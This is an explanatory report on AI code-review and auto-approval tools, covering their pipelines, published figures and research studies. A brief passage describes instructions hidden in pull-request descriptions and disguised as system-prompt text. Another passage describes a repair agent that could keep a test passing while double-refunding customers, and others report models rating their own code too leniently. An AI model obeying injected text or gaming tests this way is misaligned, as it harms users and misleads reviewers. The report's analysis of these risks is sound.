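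Anthropic has published more detail about a simpler plugin with the same name. The plugin's listing, Anthropic's *Code Review*, describes five reviewers. One looks for bugs, and another checks the change against the project's written instructions. The others use the history of the code, comments on earlier pull requests, and the explanatory notes that programmers leave in the code.

Cloudflare's engineers first gave one model a diff and asked it to find bugs. The model reported syntax errors that did not exist and suggested adding error handling to functions that already had it. The company now uses specialised agents, each with a narrow subject, such as security or performance, and a list of things to ignore. The security agent, for example, must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. The engineers found these exclusions the most valuable part of the instructions.

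This step produces a list of suspected faults. For Ana's change, an agent that looks for logic errors might report that `refund` receives pounds instead of pence. Another that checks how files work together might report that `orders.py` and `returns.py` call the same function differently. A third might report that a customer could cancel an order twice and get two refunds.

The agents may also miss the fault, and their answers may differ from one run to the next. In *Bugbot doesn't catch all issues on first pass*, a thread on Cursor's forum, someone replied that it's a known issue that one run may find only some of the faults. Uber's engineers run their reviewer five times on the final code before they count a problem as fixed, because a single run could miss it. A compiler or linter gives the same result each time it runs on the same code with the same settings.

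Text in the pull request can mislead the agents too. Someone could hide instructions for the AI in the description, disguised as part of the system's own prompt. Cloudflare removes the markers that would make this disguise work.

### Checking each suspicion

Language models raise many false alarms, so another step tests each suspicion before a programmer sees it. In Anthropic's system, this step compares the suspected fault with how the code behaves. It might find that the shop's website already blocks a second cancellation of the same order, and drop the warning about double refunds. It would keep the warning about pence, because the delivery rule treats a total of 50 as £50 but `payments.py` labels the same number as pence.

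Other systems filter their findings by score. Anthropic's plugin rates each finding from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that score at least 80. Uber uses a second model to rate each comment and sets different thresholds for different programming languages and kinds of problem. It also drops categories of comment that its programmers have tended to find useless.

Trębacz and colleagues express the choice as a formula. A finding is worth posting if this comes out above zero:

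P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose missing a real fault would waste an hour of the team's time, reading and checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. Posting a finding with an 80% chance of being right saves an average of 48 − 5 − 3 = 40 minutes. Posting one with a 10% chance loses an average of 12.5 minutes (6 − 5 − 13.5). If the fault could waste a week of work, though, even the 10% finding would be well worth posting. A single threshold for every kind of fault is therefore too crude.

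The check can also discard real faults. OpenAI deliberately accepted that its reviewer would find a somewhat smaller share of the real problems, because programmers stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong. The model's own confidence is also a poor guide to whether its review is right. Bond and Ketkar (2026) warn in *Building uReview* that a model can be completely confident about a wrong review.

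Anthropic sells a more thorough check for large changes, which runs only when a programmer requests it. Anthropic says the check independently reproduces every fault it reports. It takes 5 to 15 minutes and usually costs $5 to $25. By default, it does not review branches with more than 500 changed files or 8,000 changed lines.

### From a list of faults to a comment

Two of the agents have reported Ana's mistake in different words, so the system merges their findings. Uber does this by comparing the meaning of the comments. At Cloudflare, a coordinating agent reads all the findings, keeps one copy of each and checks the source code in uncertain cases. If two separate faults have similar descriptions, the system may wrongly keep only one.

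Anthropic's Code Review then ranks its findings. It marks a finding as "Important" if someone should fix it before the merge and as a "Nit" if it is minor. A third label, "Pre-existing", covers bugs that were there before the change. For example, while checking a pull request for the storage software TrueNAS, Code Review found that older code near the change was wiping a store of encryption keys on every sync.

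A company can change what the labels mean or limit the number of nits. A wrong label can matter as much as a wrong finding, because a busy programmer may read only the findings labeled important.

Ana's mistake is important. Code Review might post this comment beside the second line of her diff:

> **Important:** This refunds one hundredth of what the customer paid. `order.total` is in pounds, but `refund` sends its amount to the card company as pence, so a £50 order gets 50p back. `returns.py` multiplies the total by 100 before calling `refund`. The new test misses this because it replaces `refund` with a stand-in.

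Ana can open a longer explanation of how the system found and verified the problem. She can also rate the comment with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Anthropic uses these ratings to tune the product. If she writes a reply, Code Review does not answer. Cloudflare's reviewer reads replies, and if a programmer disputes a finding, the reviewer may drop it or argue back.

If Ana pushes new code during the review, the line may have moved by the time the comment is ready. GitHub can then reject the comment, and the finding appears only in the review's summary or on its details page.

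GitHub also shows an overall result for each automatic check. Code Review always sets its result to "neutral", even if it found serious bugs or crashed, so that it can never block a merge. The check's title shows when a review has failed or timed out, but a programmer who only glances at the page could mistake the lack of comments for a clean result. A failed review does not restart by itself. Companies can write a small program that reads the number of findings and blocks the merge if any are important.

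### Bugbot's repairs

Cursor's Bugbot works in much the same way but faster. By June 2026, 90% of its runs finished in under three minutes, according to *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* (Smale, Volkov and Zhao, 2026). Its Autofix feature can also try to repair the problems Bugbot finds.

When Bugbot reports a serious enough problem, Autofix starts a coding agent on Cursor's servers. The agent writes a repair, uploads it and posts the result on the original pull request. Arize's *Inside Cursor’s agent factory* describes how Cursor's agents work in a copy of a programmer's usual set-up, where they can run the changed program and record what it does.

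Cursor's *Bugbot* documentation recommends a setting that puts the repair on a new branch, a separate copy of the code that Ana can accept or ignore. A company can instead let the agent add repairs directly to her pull request. Bugbot may then find a fault in a repair and start another, so Cursor allows at most three attempts.

Ana's refund shows how a repair could go wrong. The right fix is to multiply by 100 in `cancel_order`. But her test expects the program to request a refund of 50, so it would then fail, and the agent would have to correct it too. An agent that tried to keep the test passing might put the multiplication inside `refund` instead. Ana's test would still pass, and cancelled orders would get the right refund. But refunds for returned goods would be multiplied by 100 twice, so a customer who returned £50 of goods would get £5,000.

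A repair therefore needs a review of its own. Bond and Ketkar describe a related problem at Uber, where agents also receive review comments. A wrong comment can make an agent change good code, ask for another review and then undo the change. A person would be more likely to ignore the comment.

### How Bugbot learns rules

In April 2026 Cursor released a feature that lets Bugbot adapt to each team. Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that the feature uses three kinds of feedback: programmers' downvotes on Bugbot's comments, their replies explaining what was wrong with a comment, and human reviewers' comments on problems Bugbot missed.

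Bugbot turns this feedback into a candidate rule, a written instruction that does not yet affect its reviews. It tests the candidate against new pull requests. If enough evidence supports the rule, Bugbot makes it active and includes it in the instructions for later reviews. If an active rule keeps attracting negative feedback, Bugbot can switch it off. Zhao does not say how much evidence either decision requires. Programmers can also edit or delete the rules, or add one by writing "@cursor remember" followed by a fact on any pull request.

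Suppose Ben comments on several pull requests that free delivery depends on the basket's value before vouchers. Bugbot could turn this into a rule and raise the point itself next time. Every later review could then use what Ben remembers from the advertisement, without anybody having to document it.

By the time of Zhao's post, more than 110,000 repositories had turned on learning and Bugbot had produced more than 44,000 rules, or fewer than one for every two repositories. Bugbot includes at most 100,000 characters of rules in a review, so it may leave some out if a team writes a lot of them. Programmers can ask which rules a particular review used.

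The feedback reflects what programmers like, which is not always what is correct. If a team keeps voting down accurate warnings because they are tedious to fix, Bugbot may learn to stop giving them. The feedback also depends on people continuing to review. At the company with the doubling target, people came to comment on a much smaller share of pull requests, which would leave a system like Bugbot fewer comments to learn from. Bond raised the same worry about Uber's reviewer, which had improved largely through programmers' reactions. Bond expects engineers to guide it through their decisions about architecture and the product instead.

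## How do AI reviewers compare with human ones?

In the largest comparison so far, programmers adopted human reviewers' suggestions more than three times as often as AI reviewers'. The data come from public projects and end in November 2025, and the products have improved since. Companies that sell AI reviewers publish much better figures, but these usually don't measure how often programmers adopt suggestions. Researchers have tested newer models on changes with known faults, but did not have people review the same changes.

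### What happened to 113,684 suggestions

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) draws on 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source GitHub projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation starts with a comment on particular lines of a diff, like Ben's comments on Ana's change, and includes any replies. AI reviewers started 56% of them. The researchers identified 16 AI reviewers and counted each only from the date its maker announced that it could work as an agent, which for GitHub Copilot was 19 May 2025.

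On GitHub, a reviewer can write replacement code inside a comment, and the author can accept it directly. AI reviewers included replacement code in 57% of the conversations they started, and people did in 21% of theirs. Across the 113,684 suggestions studied, programmers adopted 16.6% of those from AI and 56.5% of those from people.

A suggestion counted as adopted only if a later commit in the same pull request changed the exact line it was attached to. The new code also had to be closer to the suggestion than to the original. The researchers measured closeness by dividing the number of terms two pieces of code share by the number of terms in the longer one. Suppose Ben had suggested changing `order_total > 50` to `order_total >= 50`, and Ana had done so. Her new code would share all three terms with his suggestion but only two with the old code, so his suggestion would pass this test. The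 change also had to survive until the merge, so a good suggestion counted as a failure if nobody merged the pull request.

Programmers adopted a smaller share of AI reviewers' suggestions than of people's, but about the same number, because AI made far more. They adopted about 14,600 of 88,011 suggestions from AI and 14,500 of 25,673 from people. They therefore had to deal with about 73,000 unused suggestions from AI, compared with 11,000 from people. Among suggestions that addressed defects, they adopted about 5,500 from AI and 330 from people. People rarely proposed replacement code for a defect, although they may have described many defects in words, which this count leaves out.

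The adoption rate may also depend on whether a human or an AI made the suggestion. An author often needs a human reviewer's approval, so ignoring a colleague's suggestion can delay the change, while ignoring an AI reviewer's suggestion usually has no consequence.

Zhong and colleagues studied why programmers did not adopt 383 AI suggestions that had received replies. In 28.7% of cases, the suggestion was wrong or would have broken the code. In another 24%, the programmer fixed the problem differently, so the comment may have been useful even though the proposed code was not. A further 16.4% were unnecessary or dealt with something the code already handled. These replies may not be typical, because about 86% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended after the first comment.

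Over 95% of the AI comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements to code that already worked. Human reviewers also wrote mostly about improvements, but in 31% of their comments on human-written code, they were trying to understand the change. One reviewer asked, "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" Reviewers also discussed tests or passed on knowledge, for example by pointing the author to an existing file to use as a model. Programmers adopted 75.8% of the human suggestions that passed on knowledge, the highest rate for any kind.

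AI reviewers rarely asked questions. In 88% of their comments on human-written code, they pointed out a weakness and proposed a fix without asking a question, compared with 31% for human reviewers. This saves time if the reviewer has understood the change, but otherwise a question like Ben's about the voucher is more useful than a confident correction.

Suggestions from people also tended to make the code slightly simpler, while those from AI made it slightly more complex and added more lines. The average differences were tiny, a fraction of a line per suggestion.

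Some of the human accounts may have posted AI-written comments, which would make the comparison less reliable. A larger problem now is that the study includes none of the models released in 2026.

### Pull requests with only an AI reviewer

Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer, reported in 2025 that 80% of pull requests received no human comment when AI review was turned on. This doesn't show whether human comments would have been useful. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) examined what happened to code changes to test whether AI can review them alone.

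The researchers used a public collection of GitHub pull requests written by coding agents and found 3,109 with suitable review comments. In 2,456 of these, reviewers commented but did not formally approve the change or ask for corrections, and no review was dismissed. The researchers sorted this group by who had commented.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without a merge | Still open |
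|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| More AI reviewers than people | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Equal numbers | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% |
| More people than AI reviewers | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

The merge rates in the first and last rows differ by 23 percentage points, but a low merge rate does not mean that the reviews were bad. An author may give up on a change because an AI reviewer found a fatal fault. Maintainers may also ignore a change they never wanted, leaving only an AI reviewer to comment. The second row fits this latter explanation. Pull requests with mostly AI reviewers were merged nearly as often as those with only human reviewers, so one person's interest may have mattered more than the quality of the AI's comments.

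Chowdhury and Ferdous suspected that useless comments were part of the cause, so they calculated a signal ratio for each of the 98 pull requests that only AI had reviewed and that somebody had closed without merging:

signal ratio = (critical comments + important comments) / all comments

Critical comments are about problems such as crashes and security holes, and important ones are about problems such as slow or badly structured code. The researchers identified both by searching for keywords and checking the matches by hand. The ratio is the share of a pull request's comments that are critical or important. If one of five comments warned of a crash and another of slow code, it would be 40%. The ratio was 30% or lower in 59 of the 98 pull requests. Copilot averaged about 20% over 24 pull requests, and Cursor's reviewer averaged 43% over only five.

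The researchers conclude that noise contributed substantially to pull requests being abandoned. The study can't show this because it didn't score merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. It would also count a correct comment about a confusing name as noise if the comment contained none of the keywords. The tool with the most pull requests in this part of the study, GitHub Advanced Security, is best known for posting warnings from static analysis. The merge rates are a good reason not to take Qodo's 80% as proof that AI reviewers can work alone, but they are weak evidence of how good the reviews were.

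### The companies' own figures

Cursor compared Bugbot with five other products by resolution rate, the share of an AI reviewer's reported problems that programmers fix before merging the code. Cursor used public repositories and had a language model judge whether each comment had led to a fix. Zhao published the results in April 2026.

| AI reviewer | Resolution rate | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
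| Cursor Bugbot | 78.13% | 50,310 |
| Greptile | 63.49% | 11,419 |
| CodeRabbit | 48.96% | 33,487 |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.69% | 24,336 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 45.07% | 19,384 |
| Gemini Code Assist (Google) | 30.93% | 21,031 |

Cursor sells Bugbot, the product in the top row, and had spent months adjusting it to raise this number. The products may also have reviewed different projects. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 99% of comments from Cursor's reviewer concerned defects, while most of the other reviewers commented more often on improvements, which an author can reasonably decline. A product that offers more optional advice will have a lower resolution rate even if it finds the same defects.

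Zhao treats the problems that programmers left unresolved as false positives, but some were probably real faults that somebody ignored or put off. A programmer may also change harmless code just to satisfy the reviewer, so that a false positive is counted as a real fault.

Anthropic found that the share of its own engineers' pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using Code Review. The system found problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 problems per pull request. It found problems in 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

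The rise from 16% to 54% suggests that human reviewers had been passing many changes with little comment. It doesn't show that the AI's comments were as good as theirs, and Anthropic doesn't explain what it counts as substantive. The low error figure depends on engineers marking bad findings rather than ignoring them. Anthropic also doesn't report how many findings its engineers fixed or how many faults the system missed.

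### Why 78% and 16.6% can both be right

Cursor counted a problem as resolved if the author dealt with it in any way. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the author largely used the proposed code. Suppose an AI reviewer finds Ana's refund mistake and suggests multiplying by 100 on the line that calls `refund`. Ana might instead store every total in pence throughout the program and leave that line alone. Cursor would count the problem as resolved, but Zhong and colleagues would not count the suggestion as adopted.

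The two figures also cover different products. The 16.6% figure combines 16 AI reviewers, and Bugbot had little influence on it because 86% of Bugbot's comments named a problem without proposing a fix. Timing also matters, because Bugbot's resolution rate was 52% in July 2025, during the period Zhong and colleagues studied, and rose to 78% over the next nine months.

Zhong and colleagues also used a looser measure, closer to Cursor's, which counts any later change that dealt with the comment and survived the merge. By this measure, nearly half of the conversations people started about human-written code led to a change, compared with a quarter to a third of those AI reviewers started. This gap is much smaller than the one in adoption rates. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite an earlier analysis with a wider gap, in which programmers addressed 60% of human comments and 0.9% to 19.2% of AI ones.

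Comparing Bugbot's 78% with the 56.5% for people doesn't show that Bugbot is better, either. A fair comparison would need a resolution rate for human reviewers in the same projects, which Cursor did not calculate.

### Counting the faults nobody reported

Even a fair comparison of resolution rates would leave out the faults that a reviewer misses. Recall accounts for them, because it is the share of all real faults that the reviewer finds.

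Suppose one month's changes at Ana's shop contain 20 real faults. An AI reviewer makes 15 reports. Twelve of them describe different real faults, which the programmers fix, and three are false alarms. The resolution rate is 12 out of 15, or 80%, but the recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The resolution rate leaves out the other eight faults because nobody reported them, and they will reach customers unless a person or a test catches them.

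A company can raise the resolution rate by making its AI reviewer more cautious about commenting. The table compares the company's reviewer with a version that comments less and one that comments more.

| Reports | Real faults fixed | Resolution rate | Recall | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 25% | 15 |
| 15 | 12 | 80% | 60% | 8 |
| 30 | 18 | 60% | 90% | 2 |

If Ben reads every change carefully anyway, the quiet version may suit him best, since it never wastes his time. If nobody else will read the code, the shop should probably accept 12 false alarms to catch 18 faults. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, warns about the same trade-off, in which stricter selection makes an AI reviewer's reports more accurate but discards real faults that then don't appear in the results.

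Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench-v2* that 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but that the product found only 8.1% of the faults they were looking for. In Cursor's comparison, programmers had resolved 31% of the product's comments. Its score therefore depends on who measured it and what they counted.

### Tests with known faults

Measuring recall requires changes whose bugs are already known. Pereira and colleagues started with SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real bugs and their fixes from open-source Python projects. They traced the bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them, and kept only those that came from a single pull request and that a language model considered detectable from the code. This left 174 bugs. AI reviewers then reviewed the pull requests that had introduced them, and three language models judged whether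 the reviews had identified the bugs.

The best systems found about a third of the faults. These used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, each with instructions to criticise and revise its own review. They found 46% and 49% of the most serious faults. Both models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones may find more.

A score of a third is better than it may sound, because all 174 faults come from changes that the projects had accepted. Anyone who reviewed those changes at the time either missed the fault or let it through, so human recall on this test is zero by design. The result shows that AI reviewers can catch some of what people overlook. A test built from faults that people had caught might show that AI reviewers miss some of those.

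*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested newer models in November. Three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) reviewed 90 changes that coding agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed SWE-bench's tests, but after applying stricter tests and rechecking the results, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The models had to accept or reject each change. They could read the whole repository and run tests, but had no internet access.

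At its high effort setting, which lets the model do more work before answering, Opus rejected 30 of the 55 wrong changes and only two of the 35 correct ones. At low effort it rejected 18 of the wrong changes, and Haiku, the smallest model, rejected 12. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one in six incoming changes were wrong, 83% of accepted changes would be correct with no reviewer and 91% with Opus at high effort. That is a useful improvement for about 12 cents a review, but roughly one in eleven accepted changes would still be wrong.

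These numbers may understate how well the models did, because some of their apparent misses could have been correct decisions. The stricter tests came from the official fixes, and a fix may go beyond the original bug report. When the researchers had another copy of Opus check this, it judged that 32 of the 55 "wrong" changes failed on something the report did not require, and that only six failed on something it clearly required.

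Mislabeled test programs can make AI reviewers look better or worse than they are. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested AI reviewers on small programming exercises. When asked to explain and fix any problems, the reviewers appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs, but the figure fell to 5.9% after Farrag corrected the labels. They supplied a working fix for about nine in ten faulty programs. These exercises state everything the program must do, which a pull request seldom does.

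*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a set of small experiments with planted faults, also shows the importance of unstated knowledge. Claude found all five textbook faults, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. The next set of faults, like Ben's voucher problem, broke the conventions of a trade. One program used a flat tax rate where the law taxes each band of income differently. Claude's detection rate for these faults ranged from 0% to 100%. In the hardest case, a program used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known dates. Claude missed the fault in all five runs, each time raising a different concern and declaring the program correct.

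None of these 2026 tests gave the same changes to human reviewers, so they don't show whether AI or human reviewers find more faults. People miss faults too. In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues published a test in which 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security holes. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers did not reliably find more. A fair test would also give human reviewers as little time as they have at work.

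### When a model reviews its own work

A second reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the author. Suppose a coding agent puts a fault in 10 of every 100 changes, and an AI reviewer usually catches 60% of faults. Four faulty changes will get through. But if five of the ten faults come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, it may catch none of those and three of the other five, which is still 60%. Seven faulty changes will then get through, and the reviewer's overall recall will be 30%.

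AI reviewers often check code they wrote themselves. In Zhong and colleagues' data, AI reviewers started only 928 conversations about agent-written code, but in 872 of these (94%), the reviewer was the same agent that had written the code. The practice was still new then, but it had become common by LeadDev's survey in November 2026.

Models also tend to judge their own work generously. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rated the correctness of code changes from 0 to 10 and gave their own changes higher ratings than identical changes credited to other models. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and could make it worse.

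The problem has persisted in the latest models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how the research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of people. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met that standard, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. This evidence is indirect because the tasks were not code reviews, but a model that prefers its own weaker report to a person's better one may also be too lenient when reviewing its own code.

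One reply is that the model should review the code in a fresh session, because the original session still contains its earlier reasoning, including any wrong assumptions. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that a model that saw only the finished work did better than one that reviewed its work twice in the original session. The reviews also differed in language, which may explain part of the gain. A fresh session can remove only the influence of the earlier conversation, so if the model has never learned how a trade calculates something, it still won't know.

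Another reply is to use a different model. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents should replace human inspection, accepts that models from the same family may share blind spots. It proposes using several independent reviewers, possibly based on different models, and requiring them to agree before a change goes ahead. This would catch more faults if the models miss different ones, but it would also block more good changes. If three reviewers each independently reject 6% of correct changes, together they will block about 17%.

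There is some evidence that the choice of model matters. *The Specification as Quality Gate* repeated its test with models from several families, and detection of the trade-specific faults varied by family as well as by fault. One model may therefore have learned a convention that another has not.

A different model is not always the better reviewer, though. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) paired Claude with OpenAI's Codex on self-contained programming problems. Codex gained from reviewing its own drafts, but Claude's drafts rarely improved when Codex reviewed them and did not benefit from Claude's own review. This is probably because Claude had already checked its work more thoroughly while writing it, which left less for any reviewer to find. A company choosing a second model would do well to test it on past changes that have known faults and were written by the company's own coding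 agent.

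## When can an AI approve a change without a person?

An AI can approve a change by itself if a company allows it to. By late 2026 Cursor, GitHub, Anthropic and Greptile all offered tools that do this. Most companies that have published their rules allow it only for changes that look unlikely to do harm.

Musk's prediction depends on whether an AI's approval counts, because an AI reviewer that only comments can help Ben but not replace him. In March 2026, the month of Musk's remark, Anthropic wrote that its new reviewer "won't approve PRs — that's still a human call". In November the company released an agent that approves pull requests.

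Automatic approval also makes missed faults more serious, because Ben can no longer catch them. A company therefore has to identify the changes in which a missed fault would do little damage.

### Cursor's approval agent

Cursor sells an approval agent that is separate from Bugbot. According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, the agent can approve low-risk pull requests itself and can find people to review pull requests. A team can turn on either function or both.

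The agent can start when someone opens a pull request, and again whenever the author pushes more code. If the team wants it to use findings from Bugbot and Cursor's security agents, it waits up to about eight minutes for them. The agent will not approve the change if one of those checks is still running after that or has reported something that needs human review.

The approval agent waits only for checks on the latest commit. Some teams set Bugbot to run once per pull request, so it skips whatever the author pushes later. Ana could get a clean Bugbot review, push ten more lines, and have them approved without a Bugbot review. The approval agent would still assess those lines itself, but Cursor warns that it "does not replace a full code review".

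The agent can also rate the change's risk, and the team sets the highest level it may approve. Under Cursor's template instructions, *Assess PR risk and assign reviewers*, the agent may approve changes of very low or low risk and must never approve high-risk ones. If the author updates a change after approval, the agent must reassess it and withdraw the approval if the risk has increased.

A team can write its own rules in policy files named `APPROVAL_POLICY.md`. For each file that a pull request changes, the agent looks for a policy in the same folder and in every folder above it. The closest policy has priority, and all of them override the team's general settings. If two policies conflict and neither is clearly more specific, the agent follows the stricter one. The agent ignores any file whose name doesn't match exactly, such as `approval_policy.md`, so a naming mistake could leave part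 of a program without its rules.

Someone might also try to loosen a policy in the same pull request that they want approved under it. To prevent this, the agent reads the policy from the branch that the pull request would merge into. If it can't find that version, it requires a person.

Finally, the agent approves the change or requests a reviewer. On GitHub it requests only code owners of the changed files, people who recently worked on those files, and anyone the team has named in its instructions. If nobody qualifies, it doesn't request a reviewer.

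The agent does not block a change by declining to approve it, either. By default, the agent's check shows as successful whenever the agent finishes, even if it didn't approve the change. To stop unapproved changes, a team has to turn on a stricter setting or rely on GitHub's own approval rules.

### Three changes at the shop

Suppose Ana's shop has turned on both functions. Its help page says customers can return goods "within 30 day", and Ana adds the missing letter. Bugbot finds nothing, and the agent rates the risk as very low. The policy in the help folder allows automatic approval for text edits that do not alter a price, a date or a promise. The agent approves the change, and Ana merges it a few minutes after opening the pull request, without Ben seeing it.

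Ana's cancellation function refunds 50p on a £50 order because it mixes up pounds and pence. If Bugbot reports the bug, the agent will not approve the change. If Bugbot misses it, the agent should still rate the change as high-risk because it moves money.

The shop may have a policy for its payments folder too, but it would not apply here because Ana changed only `orders.py`. For such cases, Cursor also has a `ROUTING.md` file, where a team can describe an area in words, such as "anything that gives customers money back", and say which policy applies to it.

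The agent then asks Ben, who worked on `orders.py` last month, to review the change. A person's review is only useful if they know enough to find the fault, and Ben may not know that `refund` expects pence. The payments team would know, but Ana did not touch that team's file, so the agent has no reason to ask them unless the shop has named one of them as a reviewer.

Ana's earlier correction to the delivery rule is harder to classify. She changed a single comparison and the code was tidy, so an agent could reasonably have called it low-risk, and an AI reviewer might well have found nothing wrong. Yet Ben found the voucher problem in that change because he remembered an advertisement. The shop could require a person to approve every change that affects a price, but somebody would have to think of that rule first.

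### Copilot's approvals

GitHub, which enforces the approval rules that many projects use, began letting its AI assistant, Copilot, approve pull requests on 1 September 2026. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready for approval. The assessment has no effect on its own, but if an administrator allows it, Copilot can also submit an approval that counts towards the number a project requires. In a project that requires one approval, nobody but the author then has to look at the change.

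The feature is in public preview and is off by default. Administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and they can limit it to certain file paths. The shop could let Copilot approve changes to the help pages only. If Ana pushes new code after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would cancel Ben's.

Limiting AI approval by file path is more predictable than using a risk score, because the same file always gets the same treatment. But it's hard to tell from a path what a change does. For example, a new sentence on a help page could promise free delivery to everyone.

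Greptile's AI reviewer approves only pull requests that it has scored five out of five. A company using it can also cap the level of risk and limit automatic approval to certain pull requests. Greptile recommends automatic approval only for low-risk changes.

### How Meta chooses

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), Meta's system for automatically approving code changes. By the time of the paper, in May, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. It reviewed as many as 25,000 in a day.

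Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. Over a year, changes per developer had risen by 51% and the typical change had roughly doubled in size. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

The conditions depend on who or what wrote the change.

| Author of the change | What RADAR requires before a merge without human review |
|---|---|
| A program that makes a fixed, mechanical edit | Staff vet the program once, and no AI reads the individual changes |
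| An AI making bulk edits | Each change passes safety checks, a risk limit and an AI review |
| An AI agent following saved instructions | The same, plus 60 days without an incident from those instructions, few reversals and a daily limit |
| A person | A suitable role and experience, a stricter risk limit, an AI review and a further set of checks |

The safety checks exclude some code entirely, including open-source projects and code that falls under US financial-reporting law. Meta ranks changes by a risk score from a machine-learning model, which predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident in a running service. The default limit is the safest 5% for changes written by a person, the safest 20% for most AI-written changes, and the safest 50% for saved instructions with a good record.

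A language model then reads the change and sorts its parts into kinds that Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code, adding tests or updating documentation. It also looks for warning signs, such as a logic error or a security hole. It approves the change only if it is at least 8 out of 10 confident and finds no warning signs. Otherwise the change goes to a person. After approval, an AI-written change waits for a set time before the merge, and a person can still reject it.

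Changes that people write themselves go through two stages. If a change passes the first, its author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it also passes the second, nobody has to review it. The author can always wait for a human reviewer instead.

These limits vary across Meta. One organisation has in effect switched off the risk limit for AI-written changes and relies on the AI review.

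### Are RADAR's changes safer?

Programmers at Meta reverted RADAR-reviewed changes one-third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents one-fiftieth as often. But RADAR is supposed to receive the safest changes, which should cause fewer problems whoever reviews them, so these lower rates aren't strong evidence for automatic approval.

An example in Adams and colleagues' description of Meta's risk model shows how large this effect could be. In the example, the model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 of every 1,000 changes cause an incident, the model would flag 100 changes, including six of the harmful ones, and the other 900 would include four. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. The incident rates would differ greatly even if an AI approved all 900 unflagged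 changes without reading them.

The comparison also covers every change that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not merge, so it does not isolate the changes that no person read. Meta's experts examined the incidents by hand, and a footnote seems to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, that is better evidence than the ratios, although the paper does not say how many incidents there were.

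Adams and colleagues say their comparison does not show cause and effect. They report that RADAR approved about 60% of eligible changes after the company relaxed one of its risk limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. They don't give the earlier approval rate, so readers can't tell how much the new limit affected approvals.

The time savings are also hard to interpret. The median change handled by RADAR spent 35% less time in review than the median change reviewed by people. The paper also claims that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. The researchers probably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long to close.

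PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building AI models, has adopted the idea. In May it announced plans for an open-source version of RADAR (PyTorch, 2026), and GreenLight followed in November. Meta's own system excludes open-source code, where an author may be a stranger. PyTorch's plan therefore limited automatic approval to changes written by maintainers who could already approve changes to the files concerned. The AI would replace a second trusted person, and outsiders' changes would still need a maintainer's approval.

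### The Claude Code team

Anthropic's Claude Code team goes further than the defaults in these products. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, and an AI classifier decides whether each change needs approval from zero, one or two people. The team published its process on 15 October in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026).

Much of the checking happens before a pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh session. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs, others vote on each finding, and a separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. Anthropic's customers have to set up this block themselves.

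According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), changes to some parts of the program always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier decides. These parts include billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the tests. An agent's approval never counts as a person's, so one person and Claude cannot approve a change that needs two people.

The team also relies on catching faults after the merge. Anthropic's staff use a new feature first, the company then releases it gradually, and engineers can switch it off quickly if it fails. A missed bug in a programming tool therefore does less harm, but these steps would help the shop less. If a faulty function had refunded customers £5,000 for £50 of returned goods, Ana could restore the old code in a minute, but the shop would already have paid the money.

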